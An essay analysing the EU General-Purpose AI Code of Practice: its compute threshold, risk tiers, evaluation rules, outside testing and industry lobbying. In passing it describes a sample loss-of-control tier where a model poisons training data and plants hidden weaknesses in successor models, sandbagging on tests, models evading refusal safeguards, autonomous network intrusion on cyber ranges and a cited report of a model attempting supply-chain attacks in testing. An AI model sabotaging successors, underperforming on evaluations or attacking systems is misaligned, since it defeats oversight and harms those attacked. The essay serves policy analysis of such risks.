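### The compute threshold

A company has to do this only if its model counts as one with systemic risk, which depends largely on the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. In all three drafts of the chapter, the chairs assumed that there would be few such models and providers, and in the first two they warned that larger numbers might require a more detailed system of tiers. In their closing statement, on the Future of Life Institute page, they put the number of providers at about 5 to 15 and wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so.

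The threshold is fixed, while the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. If a leading model takes 10^27 operations to train, a model just above the threshold has used about a hundredth of that, yet it is still presumed under the Act to belong to the frontier. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the threshold captured all frontier models when the Code came out. The chairs worried that it would soon capture too many others, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

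Hundreds of models could come from a few providers, such as ten companies with twenty models each, and still fit the chairs' assumption. The Code also lets a company skip or shorten parts of the assessment for a model it treats as "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and neither its risk scenarios nor its known features can point to a material increase in risk.

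Newcomers benefit less from this because a company has to know the reference model well. The Code presumes that a company has this knowledge only for its own models and for those on which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. A start-up can't normally get that information from a rival that keeps its models closed.

Hugging Face doubted the figure of 5 to 15 because it saw more and more small teams building state-of-the-art systems, often from open components. If that trend continues, raising the threshold also has a drawback, because a team that reaches the frontier with less computation would escape the presumption and the Commission would have to designate its model individually.

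The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on something other than computing power, such as capability. They also wanted it to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. Besides limiting the numbers, this last proposal would have turned the frontier reading of Article 3(65) into enforcement policy.

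### What the Commission has done since

The Commission issued guidelines on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, to clarify when and how companies have to comply, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines involve a separate compute figure, used as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. In a working paper for the consultation, the Commission had proposed 10^22 operations for this figure, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The systemic-risk threshold stayed at 10^25 operations, and the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change it.

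By early 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and given less priority to criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It thus planned to leave the more difficult conceptual work on those criteria for later.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He also reported that "tens of models" would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold appears not to have changed since, and there seems to be no reliable public count of the models now above it. Tens of models in 2026 would be compatible with the chairs' forecast of hundreds within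 a few years, but would not confirm it.

The definition also remains unsettled for companies that haven't signed the Code. The AI Office pointed out in a note in the second draft that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, signatory or not, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in the Office's guidelines. But the chairs' list stayed in the Code, so companies that haven't signed have to work from Article 3(65) and the AI Office's interpretation of it.

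Two days before enforcement began, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarised the Commission's announcement. It listed four risks that the most advanced providers must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Code's list has chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks instead of fundamental rights. A news agency's summary is weak evidence of a legal position, but if the wording came from the Commission, the regulator may read the definition more broadly than the chairs did.

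## What became of evaluation thresholds in the EU code?

In November 2024 the chairs asked participants where to set the thresholds for unacceptable systemic risk, and for a few months they tried to make those thresholds comparable between companies. Under the final Code, each company sets its own thresholds, tests its model to a demanding standard that contains few numbers, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

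### From "tiers of severity" to each company's own scale

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to sort their models' dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards. The chairs didn't propose any tiers themselves but asked participants, in a box of open questions, what the tiers should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming.

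The drafters' plan sketched "if-then" rules: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, with KPIs Z as a guide. The plan left the specific capabilities, safeguards and KPIs to be filled in.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, five weeks later, did not include a common set of tiers, even if participants had proposed one. The chairs now wrote of "risk tiers", which a company could define by a model's capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use. They still hoped the tiers would be comparable, so companies would, "where possible", put them on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk is unacceptable. The AI Office could therefore still have set a common threshold later.

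The chairs deleted the comparable scale in the third draft. In the text that the European Commission published, they explained that the scale contradicted the flexibility the same measure gave companies to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, because a tier stated in euros of expected damage is hard to rank against one stated as a list of capabilities. But the chairs could have resolved the conflict by reducing the flexibility instead. Their choice looks like expert discretion, and their explanation leaves open whether they thought the science too immature for a common scale or preferred to let companies choose.

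The same draft came closer to a common threshold than any other text in the process, in a box with two sample tiers:

- *Cyber offence:* a model can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts.
- *Loss of control:* a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden weaknesses into the code that runs them.

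The chairs stressed that they offered the samples only to illustrate the structure of a tier and did not endorse the content. Neither sample contains a test score. For the cyber tier, the box required a level of security that it described as not yet available.

### Targets that measured effort

The second draft also contained more than twenty KPIs for the safety rules, most of them percentages with a target. Four of them show what the chairs had in mind:

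- Every identified risk has an unacceptable tier, with an explanation of how the company chose it (target: 100%).
- The evaluations behind the highest risk tier are state of the art (80%).
- The evaluations in a company's report have high internal and external validity (75%).
- Engineers spend nearly as many hours drawing out a model's abilities for the highest-tier tests as they spend on the company's largest project outside safety (75%).

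None of these targets would have specified when a company should stop. A company could have fully met the first by setting a tier so high that no model would ever reach it. Applying the second would have required deciding which evaluations are state of the art. The draft's test was whether the majority of AI safety researchers would accept them as among the best, which is hard to establish without surveying them. Under the third, a company with too many weak tests could have raised its percentage by leaving some of them out of its report, which would have given the AI Office less information.

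In December 2024 the chairs wrote that they expected the final Code to contain more detailed KPIs. Less than three months later, in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they removed all KPIs and told participants not to expect any in the final version. Their main reason was "specification gaming", or meeting the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. They also considered the count of engineering hours unsuitable for the size and structure of many companies.

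These are good reasons for dropping most of the KPIs, whoever pressed for their removal, but weaker reasons for dropping all of them. One KPI would have required companies to report the uncertainty of every evaluation they used as evidence, which is fairly hard to game. Removing the KPIs made the text less precise but not clearly less strict, because the underlying duties mostly stayed and the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties in exchange.

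### What Measure 4.1 requires

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues put the decision about acceptable risk in Measure 4.1. A company works through it in this order:

1. It defines tiers for each systemic risk. They have to be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though the company may add its tendencies, estimates of risk or other metrics.
2. It includes at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
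3. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It justifies why using the tiers in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
5. It applies them to the model with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that somebody might get around.

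If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess. The company writes all this into its safety framework, together with the safeguards it would need at each tier and an estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

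All three drafts of the code required a tier at which the risk would be intolerable or unacceptable, at least without safeguards. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not reached. A company could meet this requirement with a top tier that triggers closer monitoring, without ever identifying a capability at which it would stop.

Although the chairs left the threshold vaguer, they made the consequences of crossing it stricter. The first draft would have let a company resume work based on a cost-benefit analysis, and the third only required the comparison with the tiers to "inform" the decision.

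The drafters also stopped trying to make companies quantify risk. The third draft required companies to use their best efforts to develop numerical indicators of a model's progress towards the tiers, at least for the compulsory risks. The final text lets a company estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Its example of a quantitative estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y EUR damage" for the harm.

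### One score, two decisions

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, each test a new model on the same simulated office network with the model's safeguards switched off. Both models break in on 18 of 50 attempts, or 36%. The companies' frameworks treat this result differently:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tier that blocks release | 30% | 60% |
| Safety margin | 5 points | 10 points |
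| Score at which the company acts | 25% | 50% |
| Main justification | Attackers can try again | Real networks have defenders |
| Decision at 36% | Withhold the model | Release it |

Alder has a further tier at 70%, so each company has at least one tier that its model hasn't reached.

Alder argues that attackers can easily make repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 36% chance of success, an attacker who makes five has a 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%, chance of getting in at least once. Birch replies that real attempts aren't independent, because a firm that notices the first intrusion will block the next one. The simulated network had no security staff, so Birch expects the real success rate to be much lower.

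Both arguments are respectable, and I would not expect a regulator to refute either from the text of the Code.

 

The safety margins are easier to challenge. With only 50 attempts, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points either way, more than either company has allowed for. The AI Office could reasonably tell both companies to run more tests or widen their margins. Telling Birch that 60% is too high would be much harder, because the Office would have to show that Birch's justification fails.

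Alder's caution does little to protect the public if customers can buy an equally capable model from Birch. Before its next release, Alder may well raise its tier to 60%. It would have to record and explain the change, and Birch's existing 60% tier would be a fairly persuasive reason.

### How well a company has to test

A tier is only as good as the test behind it, and Appendix 3 of the Code is demanding about tests. It applies to the full assessment before release, while lighter, often automated checks are enough at intermediate points. Evaluations in the full assessment need three qualities:

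- *Internal validity:* the result is accurate within the test itself, for instance because there were enough attempts and the answers were not in the model's training data.
- *External validity:* the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- *Reproducibility:* other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The company also has to work hard at elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can really do through better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or additional training. It must at least match the skill of the attackers in its own risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in actual products. If Birch had tested its model without the hacking software a competent criminal would give it, the test behind the 36% result would breach this rule, whatever Birch's tier. Companies must also minimise the risk of sandbagging,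 where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Much of this depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". It defines best practice as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. The third draft used a standard from outside the industry, requiring results for the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. The chairs conceded that existing scientific standards might have flaws. Still, an inspector could have applied this standard by asking a few conference reviewers, and the final text has nothing as concrete.

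The company's own team and independent outside evaluators both have to test the model. Both need enough time, computing power and information, and, where necessary, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the outside evaluators' test runs without their permission.

A company can do without outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe", or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If the search fails, the company must treat the lack of outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its position in its report to the AI Office. A company that disliked outside scrutiny could avoid it by setting high requirements for expertise and information security, but its claim that nobody qualified would become less plausible as more specialist testing firms enter the market.

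### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The rule for similarly safe models comes close to setting a common evaluation threshold, because the new model must score no higher than an earlier, accepted one. A company whose model qualifies can skip the outside evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. The threshold is relative, since the chairs fixed the comparison and the level depends on the earlier model's score.

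That earlier model will normally have been through the full assessment. But a model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without that assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This gap will partly close on its own, because fewer and fewer new models will score as low as those of mid-2025.

The third draft had a narrower version, which covered only models that descended directly from the earlier one, such as compressed or fine-tuned copies. In that draft, the chairs warned that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The final text also lets a company compare its new model with an unrelated one, if it knows enough about that model and adds a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the reference model later loses its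 status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

### The numbers that survived

The final text is not short of numbers, but they differ in force:

| Number | What it governs | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | Time for a team to carry out its evaluations | Example of a suitable period |
| 5 random samples | Inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, for the AI Office | Minimum, and the Office can ask for more |
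| 30 business days | Delay that a company can impose before outside evaluators publish findings about a released model | Maximum, except where a longer delay is exceptionally necessary |
| 256-bit encryption | Protection of unreleased model parameters | Minimum, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
| 6 months | Interval between updated reports on a company's most capable models | Maximum, with three exceptions |
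| 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | First report on a serious incident, depending on the type of harm | Deadline, save in exceptional circumstances |
| 10 professionals, several months, up to €1 million | Outside attackers whom the company's security has to withstand | Definition |

Most of the numbers in the EU code govern procedure. None sets how likely a catastrophe may be, how much damage is tolerable, or what score should keep a model off the market. Encryption, by contrast, is mature engineering, where specialists can calculate how much work it would take to break a key of a given length.

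The definition of attackers only partly fits this pattern. In the second draft, the chairs named SL3, a security level on a scale by the American research organisation RAND. They made it an explicit minimum in the third draft and then dropped it as a requirement. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal, but the goal has to cover attackers of the size in the table who have substantial equipment but no prior access to the company. The chairs could evidently agree on figures for the size of a threat where an established field offered a way to describe it.

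The procedural numbers are also less binding than they look. The hypothetical non-profit in Lisbon wanted a minimum of thirty days for outside testing. The Code mentions twenty business days, about four weeks, but only as an example. Immature science doesn't fully explain this. The time a test needs varies with the method, but the chairs could have set a minimum with exceptions, as they did with the five samples and the limit on delaying publication.

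Some numbers were also added in later drafts. The twenty-day figure for testing time first appeared in the third draft. The chairs removed six-monthly re-evaluations in that draft to avoid unnecessary work, then added six-monthly updates of reports to the final text.

### Would a common threshold be better?

Alder and Birch illustrate the main argument for a common threshold. It is odd for only one of two equally dangerous models to be on sale, and this puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack also have no say in either company's tiers. A dispute over a company's justification may last longer than the model stays on the market.

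Opponents of a common threshold can point out that if every company had to agree to it, it might settle at the level the least cautious company would accept. Companies could also train their models to score just below the threshold on the official test while the models' underlying ability kept growing. A common threshold would also give an easy defence to a company whose model exceeded it in some untested way.

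The choice of test matters as much as the choice of threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports how OpenAI's model performed on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It would therefore have exceeded a 50% threshold only on the easy challenges. The labels are also an unreliable guide to how difficult the challenges are for a model, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse on the easy challenges (14%) than on the medium (15%) or hard ones (17%).

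A regulator could deal with this by prescribing one test for everybody, with fixed tools and a fixed computing budget, but the test may not last.

### How quickly a benchmark ages

The clearest recent evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts.

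The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

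Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that its result has limits because the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards don't count against using such a result for a threshold, because companies should test models without safeguards anyway. The lack of a security team is a stronger objection, and it is Birch's reason for discounting the score.

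If the chairs had been able to use The Last Ones in July 2025 and had set a threshold at completing it, no known model would have reached that threshold for about nine months. Eight months after the first model did, two models were beating a much harder network every time.

The line would not necessarily have been wrong. If the ability to take over a small company's network is dangerous, it remains dangerous when ten models have it. But the test can no longer distinguish between the models above the line, so any higher tier needs a new test. There is also less reason to withhold a model once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. A common threshold would therefore need an institution that replaces the test every few months, and the Commission has not yet revised even the compute threshold.

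Forecasting doesn't help much with this. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that projection too. Over a year, the earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 and the later one by a factor of nearly 6, so a regulator who had based a safety margin on the November estimate would have had to double it by the spring.

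Measure 4.1 handles this problem better. When a model reaches a company's highest tier, the company has to define another one above it, without waiting for a new law or round of drafting. The disadvantage is that the company decides where to set the next tier while under pressure to release the model.

### A company's tier in practice

OpenAI, which has signed the Code, publishes a tier that these results bear on. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can do either of two things:

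- without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The definition describes capabilities, as Measure 4.1 requires, but it contains no score. Evaluators must decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" target must be. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that on preliminary evidence it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. This is a cautious reading of an imprecise tier, because it counts doubt against the model.

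OpenAI's tier would be hard to compare with the sample cyber tier in the third draft, which depended on scale and cost. The fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9, far less than a team of human experts would charge. But an attack on one simulated network is little evidence of whether a model could match the scale of a state's cyber organisation. The same model could plausibly reach OpenAI's tier and fall short of the draft's.

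OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Under the Code, a company whose model reaches a tier, even one called Critical, can strengthen safeguards instead of stopping, provided that it finds the remaining risk acceptable. If Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, the company now needs a tier above it.

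Once a model has passed such a tier, the decision to release it depends largely on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one layer of protection, since the company also monitors accounts it considers risky. But the other 8.5% of requests to Astra got past refusal, and the Code sets no numerical limit on that share.

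## Did companies weaken the EU code?

Companies weakened parts of the Code. In the second draft, the chairs attributed several softer clauses to providers' objections. Other duties became stricter although companies opposed them. Regulatory capture is harder to establish than influence, because a change won by a company is not capture if the public stays as well protected as before, and because the chairs wrote the final text in private.

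### What changed between the drafts

The table's last column compares the final text with the first draft. For the third draft, the table gives the headline commitments because the chairs put details such as deadlines in separate measures. A model report is the document in which a company sets out a model's risks and justifies releasing it.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Final against first |
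|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the company can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similarly safe or the company finds no qualified tester | Unchanged in strength, more precise |
| Verb for that duty | "Will ensure" | "Commit to having" | "Commit to obtaining" | "Will ensure" | Unchanged |
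| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and protections | The same, in detail | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of the AI Office's mailbox | Example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker and moved |
| Assessing whether the safety framework is adequate | Every year | At least every six months | Required | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | Moved, slightly stronger |
| Model report to the AI Office | Before release | By release | Required | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Weaker |
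| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or model cards instead of reports | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |
| Serious incidents | No fixed deadline, near misses included | No fixed deadline, near misses optional | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Stronger, except on near misses |

How much the code seems to have weakened depends on which draft the final text is compared with. The chairs described the first draft as light in detail, and the second was the most demanding of the four versions on whistleblowers and adequacy assessments. A comparison with the second draft therefore shows more weakening than the last column does.

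The final code kept outside testing and tightened the exemptions, but it gave outside testers a narrower task. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company with enough in-house expertise could skip outside testing for any risk on which it had "sufficient evidence" that its model added nothing beyond the risk from models already on sale in the EU. The final exemption for similarly safe models is harder to claim, because the company has to compare benchmark scores and risk scenarios with those of a model it knows well. Under the third draft, outsiders would have assessed the systemic risk, partly by testing the model, whereas the final text only requires them to run the tests. An outside team may therefore find that a model can break into a company's network but not judge whether the provider's risk tiers are sensible.

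The rules on incidents improved most. In the second draft, the chairs told companies to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and left breaches of fundamental rights off that list. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues give companies 15 days to report such a breach. A company must also update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep its records for five years instead of one. The rules on near misses became weaker. The first draft required companies to report them, the second only encouraged it, and in the final text they appear mainly as data that a company adds to its report on an actual incident.

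The duty to publish was weakened the most. A company now has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company is the first to judge what is necessary. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allowed a company to redact commercial secrets only if disclosing them would do harm disproportionate to the benefit for society. Under the final text, it can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the public's interest in reading it.

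### Two reported removals

Torchio and Goodger list the removal of adequacy assessments and of whistleblower protection among the most notable changes in the final text. They are wrong about adequacy assessments and nearly right about whistleblower protection.

Measure 1.3 requires an adequacy assessment, in which the company examines whether its framework suits its models' risks, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed that framework. If it expects to break its own rules in future, it must make a plan to prevent that. The code no longer includes a duty from the second draft to give the AI Office the unredacted assessment within five business days. Measure 1.4 requires companies to give the Office the framework and its updates, but doesn't mention the assessment. So companies still have to assess themselves, but the Office may no longer see the result unless it asks.

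The final text keeps whistleblower protections only as examples of a "healthy risk culture", which Measure 8.3 requires. The measure lists seven possible signs of such a culture, joined by "and/or". Two of them are telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A company could point to some of the other five instead, such as surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

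EU law fills part of this gap. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report infringements of the Act, and the Code leaves that protection intact. But an engineer may believe that a model is dangerous even though her employer has followed every rule. Her position is less certain under the final text than under the third draft, whose commitment protected any worker who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, even without a breach.

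Measure 1.2 requires companies to assess risks continuously over the model's whole life, with lighter tests at trigger points that can include stages of development. This conflicts with Torchio and Goodger's further claim that the Code has lost "any safeguards against systemic risks throughout model development". Their complaint that the AI Office gets documents too late is fair for model reports, but not for the framework. A company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and give it to the Office within five business days of finalising it, so the Office should normally have it about a week before release.

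### A contrast from the copyright chapter

It is much harder for a regulator to prove that a company failed to make "reasonable efforts" to achieve a result than that it failed to "ensure" the result, because the regulator must show that the company didn't try properly, not just that the result didn't occur.

The chairs' second draft included a copyright measure headed "Prohibit copyright-infringing uses of the model". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft replaced this prohibition with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The campaign group sees this as part of a pattern of obligations becoming encouragements between the two drafts.

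The safety commitments don't fit that pattern well. The draft that the campaigners criticise strengthened the main commitment on outside assessment, from "enabling" it "as appropriate" to "obtaining" it. Where the chairs did soften the safety chapter, they mostly kept the verb and added a condition, as with publication, or turned a duty into an example, as with whistleblowers. A source at a non-profit told the campaigners that industry had pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

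### What the chairs wrote about their reasons

The best evidence of why the code changed comes from the chairs. In the second draft, they added boxes explaining what they had changed and why, and they mention providers in several of them.

One box concerns the timing of model reports. The first draft required companies to send them to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before release. Providers worried that this implied they needed approval. The chairs wrote that they had therefore "clarified" that the report was due at release and not before, but this was a change, because the first draft had plainly required the opposite.

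In another box, the chairs overstate a concession. Providers had complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome, and the chairs replied that they had eased the duty by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information. The first draft already allowed this, in almost the same words. The real concession was that companies could instead publish a model card, a shorter document they typically release with a new model anyway. The boxes are therefore good evidence that providers' objections prompted changes, but less reliable evidence of how large those changes were.

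The box on outside assessment records that some participants wanted stricter rules than in the first draft, while others wanted the commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were still too few outside assessors and feared that a system of approval would be introduced indirectly. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory tests. The chairs responded by specifying when a company needs outside assessors and stressing that it may disagree with their recommendations. Someone who had read only one side's comments would have credited either the providers with softening the duty or the other stakeholders with preserving it.

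This evidence doesn't show whether the changes amount to capture. Article 55 creates no approval stage, so the chairs may have decided that the providers were right about the law. Torchio and Goodger, who don't sell models, consider the later deadline dangerous because a regulator might not discover a new risk until it is too late. The later deadline probably satisfies Article 55, but it protects the public less than the first draft did.

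The final text has no explanatory boxes of this kind.

### The leaked lobbying papers

The best-known argument that companies captured the code comes from an investigation Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in April 2025. The two groups drew on interviews and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. In one of its own papers, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach".

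The campaigners found that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. The campaigners conclude that the two competitors had coordinated their positions and "got their way".

The first conclusion is plausible, although both companies may have copied a text from a trade association. The identical wording shows how the companies lobbied but not how the chairs decided. The papers went to governments, so they could have affected the draft only if they persuaded officials who then persuaded the chairs, or if they reached the chairs another way. The chairs' own reason was that they thought systemic risks had to be specific to the most advanced models. Google may have persuaded them of this, or they may have reached that view on their own and perhaps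 been relieved that Google agreed.

The investigation also ended too early to cover the final text, in which the chairs reversed some of the companies' gains. That text requires companies to at least consider discrimination when they search for systemic risks.

### How political scientists measure influence

Political scientists' standard way to study whether commenters influence rules is to collect the comments on a draft, code each one by whether its author wants more or less regulation, and check which way the rule moved between the draft and the final version. If rules tend to move towards one group's comments, that group probably has influence.

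Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?*. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters did not, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. In the EU, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compared outcomes with groups' positions on 70 legislative proposals in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*. They found that business groups were less successful than citizen groups, partly because they were often defending existing rules against a Commission that wanted new ones. Neither study covers a code written by appointed experts, but together they suggest that business influence depends heavily on the institution.

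A close match between companies' requests and the drafters' changes can overstate the companies' influence. Suppose that a draft has 50 clauses, that companies ask for 20 of them to be softer, and that the drafters soften 12 of those (60%). If the drafters also soften 12 of the 30 clauses that no company complained about (40%), then at that rate they would have softened about 8 of the 20 without lobbying. Lobbying would therefore explain only about 4 of the 12 changes.

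The true figure could be even lower. Companies may complain most about badly drafted clauses, which the drafters would have rewritten anyway. A lobbyist who hears that a change is coming also has an incentive to ask for it and take the credit.

Companies' influence could also be greater than a comparison of drafts shows, because drafters who expect an angry reaction may never write a strict clause. This is a real risk for the Code because, as Lacourt reports, providers had their own workshop before the first draft appeared. Companies may also ask for more than they want, so that they still get what they want if drafters refuse part of the request.

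A proper study of the Code would need the submissions themselves, most of which remain unpublished.

### Eight requests and what became of them

Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register allow a small version of the exercise. Both concern the second draft, and neither names its author. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* goes through the measures in detail, while *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is a shorter attack on the whole draft. The table follows eight of their requests on safety:

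| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the target for engineering hours | No KPIs at all | Granted |
| Cut back "excessive" public transparency | Summaries, and only where necessary | Mostly granted |
| Replace six-monthly framework assessments with updates when risks change | Yearly assessments, and sooner when risks change | Partly granted |
| Make security rules less prescriptive | List of measures, with alternatives if the company justifies them | Partly granted |
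| Prefer independent testing to compulsory outside risk assessments | Compulsory outside testing, with two exceptions | Partly granted |
| Stop requiring reports every six months | Updated model reports every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Mostly refused |
| Loosen the rules on outside evaluators' access and resources | Adequate access, information, time and computing power | Mostly refused |
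| Limit evaluation to the model, without the products built on it | Tests must match the model's expected use in products | Refused |

The companies' record is mixed, but eight requests are far too small a sample for statistics. This count also gives every request equal weight, and the companies may have cared more about one of them than about the other seven combined.

Even for the companies' clearest success, the cause is hard to identify. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned that the KPIs would set "perverse incentives", and the chairs later dropped them for much the same reason. But the chairs had already written in the first draft that KPIs should be robust to "circumvention or misspecification", before they had proposed any for companies to attack. The companies may have persuaded the chairs that the problem was worse than they thought, or may merely have agreed with them.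 If a company did win with a good argument, the consultation worked roughly as intended.

Protection for whistleblowers became much weaker although neither paper mentions them, so lobbying may not explain all the weakening of the code. But companies could have raised the issue in workshops or in papers that have not leaked.

### The companies' case

Companies saw the process differently. Google had complained of being outnumbered, and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* describes the working groups as led by "members of civil society", although the AI Office had chosen the chairs for their expertise and independence. Numbers decide little in a process without votes, but being outnumbered was still a real disadvantage if business's influence grows with its share of the comments, as Yackee and Yackee found in the United States. In that case, the separate workshops made up for some of the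 disadvantage.

Their legal objection was that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. The same paper complained that the chairs had revived ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". The best example is outside testing, which the Act did not yet provide for, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out when the first draft was published. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who should do it, and Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an alternative to internal testing. A company could fairly feel that the chairs had made an optional measure mandatory.

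The chairs could respond that Article 55 also requires evaluation to reflect "the state of the art". If outsiders reliably find dangers that a company's own staff miss, a company that relies on its staff alone does not meet that standard. The European think tank interface (2025) argued that stringent outside assessments are vital because they protect the integrity of the safety process. A company that evaluates its own model has an interest in a good result. Companies would also have learned nothing new from a code that merely repeated Article 55.

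I find the practical objection most persuasive, at least for 2025, because a rule doesn't protect people if nobody can follow it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* predicted that compulsory outside assessments would create bottlenecks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also from the register, welcomed several improvements but still found provisions that the "ecosystem" wasn't ready to implement, and warned that they would use up finite resources for managing risk.

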